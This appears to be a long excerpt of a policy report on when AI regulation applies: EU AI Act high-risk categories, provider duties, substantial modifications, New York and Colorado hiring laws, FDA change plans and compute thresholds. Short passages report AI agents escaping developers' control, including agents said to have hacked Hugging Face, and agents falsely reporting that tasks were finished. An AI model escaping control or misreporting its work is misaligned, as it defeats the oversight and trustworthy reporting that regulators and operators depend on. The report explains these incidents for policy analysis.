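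AI systems that work together count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A part that would qualify for an exception by itself loses it in such a combination, because the European Commission wants to prevent providers from splitting a high-risk product into parts that look harmless. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, provided the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

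A CV summariser that feeds a separate scoring product would probably fall under this rule, but a program that only removes duplicate files might not. The law firm Freshfields calls this a limited carve-out for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

The rule categorizes the combination but does not settle who is responsible for it. If a customer connects products from two vendors, each vendor can say it never offered the combination. CERRE asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the providers of the parts and whoever connected them.

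### A recruitment tool built for the purpose

The draft treats recruitment as starting before anyone applies, with searches for possible candidates and job advertisements aimed at particular groups. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications performs a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, the European Commission considers it high-risk, because the qualifications help decide who gets the job.

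Once applications arrive, converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories is preparatory, but suitability scores are not, and neither are comparisons with the job description or competence profiles that shape the shortlist. A tool is high-risk if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, for instance by moving some applications to the top, even if it does not determine who gets hired. One of the draft's examples is a tool that labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit" and names the top five. Recruiters can overrule it, but it is still high-risk because they use its ranking as a main input.

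CERRE describes a company that builds a tool of this kind on top of a general chat system. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs, sends them to the underlying model with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Changing what the system is for is enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model and the vendor did not release the chat system as a high-risk product.

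### How the provider's duties move to a customer

This result follows from Article 25(1)(c), which applies to anyone who turns a system not classified as high-risk into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose. That person or firm takes on the provider's duties, including assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system.

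The new provider may know very little about how the system works, so Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help. The 2026 amendment made this duty more specific. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, the original provider must, where relevant:

- supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance
- disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails
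- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general assistants have a strong incentive to do so. A customer that ignores the restriction takes on all the duties of a provider but has no right under this article to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

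CERRE points out that the Act does not explain where a vendor using this opt-out must put the restriction, or whether the vendor must also block the forbidden uses technically. A separate paragraph, which has no such opt-out, requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. A vendor that opts out of one duty to help might therefore still have another.

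The customer also appears to have no direct duty to tell the vendor that it has changed the system's purpose. A vendor that sells access to thousands of customers through an API may never find out. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle some of these points.

Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already classified as high-risk, so its effect depends on how the vendor presented the product. If the vendor advertised an assistant for any office task, the Commission's draft would treat the assistant as high-risk from the start and leave the duties with the vendor. But if the vendor consistently excluded recruitment, the duties would pass to an employer that used the assistant for recruitment. Two employers could therefore use near-identical software in the same way and have very different duties because of what their vendors had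 written.

### The general assistant in the HR department

In CERRE's harder case, recruiters use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the recruiters' employer a provider.

Part of the uncertainty is about which tasks count. Under the Commission's draft, comparing candidates with a job's requirements is a listed use if it influences the shortlist, even when a recruiter does the final ranking. Summaries are harder to classify because they do more than change the format but don't score anyone. A summary that omits a candidate's only relevant qualification can harm the candidate as much as a low score.

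The other part is whether anyone has changed the system's intended purpose. A recruiter who types a question into a chat window has not changed the purpose stated in the provider's documents, but an HR department that writes standing instructions for ranking applicants comes much closer to doing so. Shared prompts, training sessions and a manager's remark that the assistant is good at shortlists fall between these two cases.

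CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers, which would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A company with a dozen recruiters is poorly placed to document and assess a general assistant that someone else built. But if the threshold is so high that only a written decision counts as a change of purpose, an employer can best avoid being treated as a provider by never writing anything down. Its applicants would then not be protected by the duties that would apply to a dedicated tool with the same effect.

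CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies that sell or use general assistants would benefit from a high threshold. The uncertainty CERRE describes is still real, because it follows from the wording of the article. CERRE recommends that the guidance explicitly address systems that come to serve a high-risk purpose through the everyday actions of staff.

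General assistants outside the high-risk category also have no initial assessment against which to compare later uses. A dedicated screening tool has one that describes its purpose. If the retailer that owns the tool starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, someone can compare the new use with that description and ask whether it is a "substantial modification".

### An agent that takes on a sensitive task

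Article 25(1)(c) is also hard to apply to agents, because it is written for cases where somebody changes a system's purpose. If an agent starts sorting job applicants as a step towards clearing an inbox, nobody has decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE argues that the article is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks how the agent's provider and the company using it should share responsibility.

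The Commission's draft partly answers this objection. If a vendor advertises an agent for every kind of office task, foreseeable work on job applications is already part of the intended purpose, so the purpose doesn't have to change later for the system to be high-risk. But the draft's rule on linked actions requires an intended high-risk purpose. If the vendor has consistently excluded recruitment and the agent does it anyway, there may be no high-risk system and no new provider.

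A regulator could close this gap by treating access as a change of purpose. An administrator who connected an agent to the hiring records would then trigger a new classification. The connection would be easy to date and prove, but the rule would also cover an agent that reads those records only to find a phone number. The rule would in effect add a deployment-based trigger to a law that mostly classifies systems by purpose.

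### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to decide for themselves whether its function-based trigger applies to them. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The audit compares how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

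The trigger has two parts. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the output counts for more than any other criterion
- the employer uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement

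Unlike the EU test, this one depends on what the employer does rather than what the vendor wrote, so a vendor can't avoid it by wording a brochure carefully. But the answer depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which nobody outside the company can see. An employer can say, often sincerely, that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit.

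The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not meet the definition. The researchers call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. An employer that concludes a tool is not covered does not have to publish, or even record, its reasons. The study is therefore strong evidence that the public could not tell how many employers broke the law, but it gives little indication of the actual number.

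*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two in about two years. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about tools covered by the law did not reach the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

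The difference between one case and 17 suggests that part of the problem was too little effort on enforcement, which a city could fix without changing the definition. But complaints are a poor way to find these violations, because a rejected applicant sees a short email and rarely knows whether software produced a score, let alone how much it counted.

A tool can also drift into the definition as people change how they use it. Suppose recruiters read every CV in January and look at the tool's score afterwards. By June they are busy and read only the CVs with high scores. The tool, the contract and the official hiring policy are unchanged, but the score now counts for more than anything else, so the employer needs an audit. In Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that such a change can happen without anyone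 deciding on it.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, was broader. It covered systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in one. Such decisions affect a person's access to, or terms for, things like education, employment, loans, housing, insurance, health care and legal services. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system, and most deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and impact assessments.

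The definition explicitly exempted chatbots with a suitable acceptable use policy, along with spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A chatbot would have lost its exemption once an employer relied on it to choose between applicants, regardless of the vendor's policy. On paper, this trigger handled category drift better than the EU's, though an employer would still have had to notice that the tool's use had changed.

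Nobody tested this in practice, because legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law still applies to consequential decisions, but the test is now whether automated technology "materially influences" them. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and requires that people receive notice, an explanation after an adverse decision, and a chance to correct their data and ask for human review.

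Colorado's replacement law makes being in the category less burdensome, so deployers have less reason to argue that they are outside it. It also relies more on affected people to read the notice and object. Colorado has no enforcement record yet, and evidence about function-based triggers in hiring still comes mainly from one city.

### Weighing triggers based on function

The strongest argument for a function-based trigger is that it applies to the uses that cause harm. A rejected applicant loses the same job whether a frontier model or a small program produced the ranking. The duties can also be suited to the use. Under the EU Act, according to Osborne Clarke's text, an employer using a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about it. These duties all suit a hiring tool, and none depends on which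 model the tool uses.

Defining the rules by use rather than by technology also helps them last. A provider can replace its model without the legislator having to update a definition. The list of uses changes much more slowly than model capabilities do, because people have long needed jobs, loans and school places.

A system's use is often hard to establish. Under the EU law, the main evidence is what the provider has written, and under the New York law, it is what the employer believes about its own recruiters. All three laws also depend on how much an output influenced a person's decision, using phrases such as "materially influence", "substantially assist" and "substantial factor". Companies do not normally measure this influence. An employer could do so by having recruiters assess a sample of applications without seeing the scores, then comparing the results with assessments made with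 the scores, but none of the three laws requires this for a system to stay outside the category.

The Commission's draft is the most resistant to this problem, because it disregards human approval and attributes foreseeable uses to vendors that don't rule them out. But it is so broad that a vendor could have to prepare a general assistant for high-risk duties because of uses that most of its customers will never try. Vendors will probably respond with long lists of excluded uses. These lists don't stop a recruiter from asking the assistant for the three best candidates, though they help the vendor show that the responsibility lies with the employer.

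A list of uses also misses harms from uses that aren't on it. The European Commission must review Annex III every year and can add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require an amendment to the Act. If an elderly person comes to depend on a household robot as their main companion, that dependence alone does not make the robot's use a listed one.

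Some harms arise outside any intended use. Uuk describes the EU's concern in autumn 2026 about incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, including one in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. No one had chosen hacking as the system's purpose, so a longer list of purposes would not have covered it. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever a customer uses the model for. It asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices.

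## When a change after release calls for a new assessment

A dedicated CV-screening tool is almost certainly high-risk under EU law because it ranks job applicants. The vendor assesses the tool before release, but the vendor and its customers then keep changing it. After enough changes, the assessment may no longer describe the tool accurately, even if the category is still right. The EU AI Act deals with this through the *substantial modification*, a change after release that obliges someone to assess the system again.

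### The European test

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a recruitment tool, the provider normally does this itself. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification by comparison with that assessment, and applying it comes down to five questions:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment? If so, the modification is not substantial.
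2. If not, does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data or human oversight?
3. Does it alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If the answer to question 2 or 3 is yes, the modification is substantial.
4. Who made the change? If it was a customer or another company, that party becomes the provider of the modified system.
5. What has to happen next? The modified version counts as a new system, so its provider must assess it again.

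The word "affect" in question 2 is a problem because an update can affect compliance by improving it. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product law, defines substantial changes more narrowly. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial when the first risk assessment did not allow for it, or when it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, so that the product needs further safeguards. An update that makes a screening tool more accurate for everyone would clearly not be substantial under that test, but it might be under the Act's own wording.

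On question 3, CERRE considers a move from one listed use to another a substantial change. It is less sure when a system does more within the same listed use.

Under the Blue Guide, a provider doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) stresses the delay while a provider waits for a new certificate, but this delay mainly affects products that need an outside assessor. A recruitment vendor does not need one, though it has to redo its own paperwork and testing.

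Official guidance on these questions is late. Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25, which passes a provider's duties to other parties. The Commission planned to publish guidance on many practical issues during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). By early December there was no sign of either set of guidelines.

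In the meantime, providers can at least keep good records. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for recording each relevant change, its date, the person responsible and the reason for it. The provider must also state whether the change was a substantial modification, which the checklist cannot determine.

### Four changes to a CV-screening system

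CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a screening tool. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a set competency profile. In the main version of the case, the retailer's HR department starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes to the tool's purpose, data and functions, CERRE considers them likely to be substantial, in which case the retailer would become the provider.

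CERRE then describes milder versions and mostly leaves the answers open. The last column below is therefore an inference from the definition.

| Change | Who makes it | What the answer depends on | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Retailer | How the vendor described the assessed purpose | Substantial for jobs unlike shop work |
| HR regularly retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications | Retailer | Whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits on the results | Open, if there was no plan |
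| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Retailer, through the vendor's own settings | Whether the vendor tested those settings | Not substantial within the tested range |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes markedly | Vendor | Whether the initial assessment covered a new model | Substantial, if it did not |

Extending the tool to all vacancies needs no technical work, and the tool still only ranks outside applicants. But a profile that suits shop assistants may reward weekend availability, which is a poor way to judge an accountant. If the vendor had assessed the tool for "all roles at a retail company", the extension would have stayed within that purpose, but the vendor would also have had to show that the tool worked for accountants.

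CERRE notes that retraining may slightly shift performance between demographic groups, although it looks even more like routine maintenance because the new data are of the same kind as the old. If the retailer hired mostly students last summer, a tool retrained on that year's applications may start to rank older applicants lower. A vendor could plan for this by stating in advance how often customers may retrain the tool and how far the shortlisting rates for different groups may move. Without such a plan, an HR department could take on a provider's duties by doing what it regards as maintenance.

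The scoring weights are awkward because the vendor supplied the controls and plainly foresaw that customers would use them, but is unlikely to have tested every combination. An employer that doubles the weight on unbroken work history will lower the ranking of parents returning to work, even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. A careful vendor would stop customers from choosing settings outside the range it had tested.

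With the new model, at least the right party is in charge, because the vendor makes the change and knows it. The vendor might first try the model on a tenth of the applicants, a common practice called A/B testing. CERRE points out that this could count as either research on a new version or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, real-world testing has its own route, with a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

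The modification test can also cover a change that doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the Act. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a ranking tool is in the same category whether or not a recruiter approves each rejection. But *Update Opacity* (2026) lists a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" among the changes of purpose that require a new assessment. On that reading, an employer that removes the approval step from a high-risk tool has made a substantial modification. If the step remains but recruiters approve everything without reading it, there is no change to assess and so no substantial modification.

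In all four variants, whether a change calls for a new assessment depends largely on how much the vendor covered in the initial one. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses its tool for many roles, settings and future models does more work at the start but spares itself and its customers later reassessments. The risk is that vendors will describe future changes vaguely. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a planned change needs.

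### A hospital update that disturbs other systems

CERRE's hospital case involves four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It uses tight alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, so that nurses do not face constant false alarms.
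- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

The vendor of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification.

The old version might rate an 80-year-old patient as high-risk and the new version rate the same patient as low-risk. The new rating may well be better. But the vendor of System C validated its alarm thresholds on the old ratings, so it now takes a larger change in the patient's vital signs to trigger an alert from C. D may then give an intensive-care bed to someone else.

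The five questions do not identify this problem. For System A, the inquiry ends at question 1. For B, C and D, the questions do not apply because nobody has changed those systems. If anything was modified, it was the combination, which no vendor ever assessed.

CERRE refers to two other relevant parts of the Act. Providers must monitor their systems after release, and Nannini and colleagues explain that this includes interactions with other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their suppliers. But the vendor of System A may not be a supplier to the vendor of System C, because the hospital connected the two products.

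The hospital is best placed to prevent the harm. It could run the new version of A on last year's patients, pass the ratings to B, C and D, and see which alarms and doses would have changed. That would take time and skilled staff, and the hospital has no reason under the modification test to do it for an update that its vendor correctly calls routine.

### Agents that change without a release

The hospital's update had a specific date, but an AI agent can change its behaviour without anyone releasing a new version, as it builds up memory, finds new tools or learns from feedback. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change and apply Article 3(23) to each.

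Choosing among documented and tested tools is not a modification, because the provider foresaw it. Further training on users' data may be a substantial modification, but Article 43(4) of the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance for a system that continues to learn. Emergent drift is harder to classify because nobody planned it.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place a high-risk agent on the EU market if its drift is untraceable. They argue that a provider has to show that its system remains accurate, robust and open to human oversight, keep adequate logs, and monitor the system after release. To do so, it has to know whether the agent still behaves as it did when the provider assessed it. But an agent built on a language model can use different tools and produce a different result when given the same request twice. Without a record of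 the agent's tools, memory and rules at each point, the provider cannot distinguish this ordinary variation from a lasting change, so it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements.

Testing every possible sequence of tool uses before release is impractical, because an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* of them. Ten tools and five steps already allow 100,000 sequences.

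Nannini and colleagues also see a deeper mismatch between agent drift and European product law. The Blue Guide's test was meant for separate events, such as a firmware update, after which someone supplies the modified product. An agent may drift without any such event to assess or any new supply.

Their remedy is to treat the agent's running state as something with versions, like software. At a minimum, a provider would:

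- save the list of tools, the memory and the rules at set intervals
- compare the agent's behaviour continuously with the behaviour it assessed
- set thresholds beyond which a change automatically leads to a review
- write down how it decides whether a change meets the legal definition

For a recruitment agent, this could mean keeping 500 old applications as a fixed test. The provider would run them several times at the initial assessment to learn how much the rankings vary between runs. It would then repeat the test every week on a copy of the live agent, with its current memory and tools. If the results moved outside the normal range, the saved versions would help identify the cause. The provider should also check the hiring system itself to see what the agent did, because Nannini and colleagues cite research in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

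The conclusion covers only agents whose drift is untraceable, so a provider with good records could still sell a high-risk agent. Nannini and colleagues call it the current legal position, but they were writing in April 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They accept that a provider does not have to solve every technical problem before release, as long as it has identified the risks, documented how it reduces them and can detect when its measures fall short. Regulators and courts have yet to decide how much traceability is enough.

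A stricter proposal, in *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), is to compute a digest (a kind of fingerprint) of a system's configuration and treat any change in the digest as a substantial modification. Claims of conformity would also state a level of confidence and expire after a set time. The digest would settle whether the configuration has changed, but a corrected typo in the agent's instructions would count as much as a new model. The expiry date may be more useful, because it requires a new assessment even when nobody has noticed a change.

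CERRE suggests something similar but lighter, a periodic review of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Suppose each monthly update lowers the shortlisting rate for applicants over 50 by half a percentage point. No single update looks important, but after a year the rate has fallen by six points. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one will miss the total decline, so the review has to compare the current version with the one the vendor originally assessed. CERRE acknowledges that these reviews would raise compliance costs, and it wants routine updates to stay outside the rule so that vendors are not afraid to improve their products.

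### General assistants with nothing to compare

All these methods need a baseline. A general office assistant outside the high-risk category lacks one because it has no conformity assessment to record which changes its provider foresaw. CERRE concludes that the rules on substantial modification do not work the same way for such systems.

For example, one employer might rank job applicants with a dedicated tool, while another has gradually come to use its office assistant for the same task. Both vendors then replace the underlying model, and both tools start to treat gaps in a CV differently. Only the vendor of the dedicated tool has to ask whether it has made a substantial modification. The assistant's vendor may still have duties for other reasons, such as if its advertising made recruitment part of the intended purpose.

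The Act has a separate rule for an ordinary system that becomes high-risk through a change of purpose, and it applies a test based on computing power to companies that modify a general-purpose model. Neither involves comparing an assistant's behaviour before and after an update.

An employer could create its own baseline by recording, on the day it introduces the assistant, what staff may use it for, which data it can read and which actions it can take without approval. This record would not be a conformity assessment, and the Act does not require it for ordinary systems. But it would let someone check a year later whether the assistant or its use had changed.

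### Change plans for medical software in the United States

American regulators of medical software have tried to settle question 1 before the change happens. A maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, and reissued it in August 2025.

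FDA guidance recommends that a plan describe the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The maker then has to keep to the plan. In their summary of the reissued guidance, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note that it also explains when a change still requires a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan does not give general permission for a device to learn by itself, or for the maker to add new uses or replace the model as it likes.

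Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The maker had to test the new version on patients whose data had not been used in training, and show that it was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

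The targets are fixed at the original authorisation, which prevents small losses from accumulating over several updates, at least in overall performance. Such losses could accumulate if a maker only had to show that each version was not noticeably worse than the last.

Few makers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found authorised plans for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4 percent) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 72 percent included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol for making them, an impact assessment and a plan for telling users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*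 found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 (16.7 percent). The two counts use different samples, and nobody has reconciled them.

It is unclear why more makers have not obtained plans. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained them, and concluded that some unidentified barrier must be holding others back. The method was also new during the period they studied, and some makers may not have intended to change their software. Most AI-enabled devices on the market are "locked", meaning they do not learn after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI.

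A locked model is not modified after release, but it can still become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture this slow decline because it is not a reportable event. Strict rules on modifications can make the problem worse. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of reassessment in Europe often leads makers to sell devices with locked models. The reform would introduce American-style change plans into EU medical law. But a plan can cover only changes that the maker can predict, and makers of innovative systems often cannot do so.

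The AI Act already excludes planned changes from the definition of a substantial modification, so a recruitment vendor could write a similar plan. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising it, while the recruitment vendor would normally assess its own. Such a plan could work well for retraining or a new model, where the vendor can name the change and set limits on the results. It could not cover an agent that takes up a task nobody expected.

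### Systems released before the deadline

Many high-risk systems will have no conformity assessment even after the Act's main duties begin, because they were released before then. Article 111 exempts them from those duties until their design changes significantly. The 2026 amendment postponed the start of those duties, to December 2027 for recruitment tools, which also gave vendors more time to release systems under this exemption.

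The Act's recitals describe a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The definition of a substantial modification depends on which changes the vendor foresaw in its initial assessment, so it is of limited help for older systems, whose vendors never did one. One reading is that every important change to an older system counts as unforeseen. A vendor would prefer to argue that its usual updates were always part of the design.

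A similar problem arose under European medical law with devices certified under older rules. EU authorities responded with guidance that includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. CERRE recommends similar lists of examples for the AI Act.

Until such guidance exists, the exemption rewards vendors for releasing a product before the deadline and then changing it as little as possible, or in steps small enough to look routine. It also discourages changes that would help people. If a vendor discovers in 2029 that its older tool underrates women, a major redesign could fix the fault but would trigger the full set of high-risk duties. A small patch would be cheaper but would leave part of the problem in place.

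American nonbank banks similarly kept their old terms for years, but software is harder to preserve than a bank charter. Model developers retire old models, so a vendor that relies on another company's model may be forced to replace it. Customers also expect new features, and some may insist on a tool that meets the current rules. These pressures should shrink the exempt group over time, but they will have little effect on a vendor that runs its own model and has satisfied customers.

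The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but the Act sets no end date for a private employer's screening tool.

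## Triggers based on what the model can do

A capability-based trigger applies to the model underneath a product, whatever the product is for. A rule-maker can base it on a proxy for capability or on a direct test. The usual proxy is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A direct test, or *evaluation*, checks whether the model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and compares the result with a threshold.

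Training compute is a proxy for danger that a developer can calculate before training starts. An evaluation measures something much closer to the danger itself, but it needs a model to test, and a reassuring result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The EU, California and New York use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and those duties include assessing what the model can do.

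### Compute thresholds in current law

These laws count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU AI Act does not specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it took ten times as much compute to train.

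| Threshold | Where it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, and generates language, images or video | EU | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The duties above, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model |
| 10²⁶ operations | California; New York from 1 January 2027 | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
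| 10²⁶ operations, and yearly revenue over $500 million | California; New York from 1 January 2027 | The duties above, plus a published framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of the risk assessments |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot cite its safety measures to avoid the classification, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses.

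The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

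California's Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers above the revenue threshold must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

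New York's RAISE Act copies these definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). It also adds a kind of registration. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years or when the information materially changes. Registration was already open in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

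### Working out a model's compute

The Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for many large language models:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

Here *C* is the training compute, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to pass one token through the model, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

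Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at 90 percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 9 percent of the American one. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial and error on set tasks, the model crosses the EU threshold, because EU law counts cumulative compute and the total is now 1.05 × 10²⁵. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, but expects a developer whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring the total.

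A second formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take three weeks to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who knows roughly how many chips a company rented, and for how long, can therefore check whether its figure is plausible.

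Under the guidelines, the total includes compute spent on generating private training data, even for samples the developer throws away, but not compute spent on safety tests or failed experiments.

### Modifying someone else's model

A company that modifies another firm's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the invented model, the limit is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it further on about 5.8 trillion tokens.

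If an employer trains the model further on 100,000 old job applications of 1,000 tokens each, the training takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/58,000 of the limit. It could still teach the model to prefer the kind of people the company used to hire.

The one-third rule is meant to identify large changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a change in which job applicants the model favours is none of these. Modifying the model does not make the employer a model provider, though the employer might have duties under the separate rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the limit and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

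California also counts later training towards its threshold. But it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a small firm that adapts a frontier model with a little extra training appears to fall outside the definition.

The EU treats changes by the original provider differently. It counts everything the provider does to a model after the main training run begins, whether before or after release, as part of one lifecycle. Throughout that lifecycle, the provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. This avoids much of the trouble with substantial modifications of high-risk systems, because the assessment is ongoing and the provider does not have to decide whether an update is big enough to require a new one.

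### Testing for dangerous abilities

The American laws let large developers choose their own capability thresholds. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law) requires them to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they reduce that risk. California requires nearly the same.

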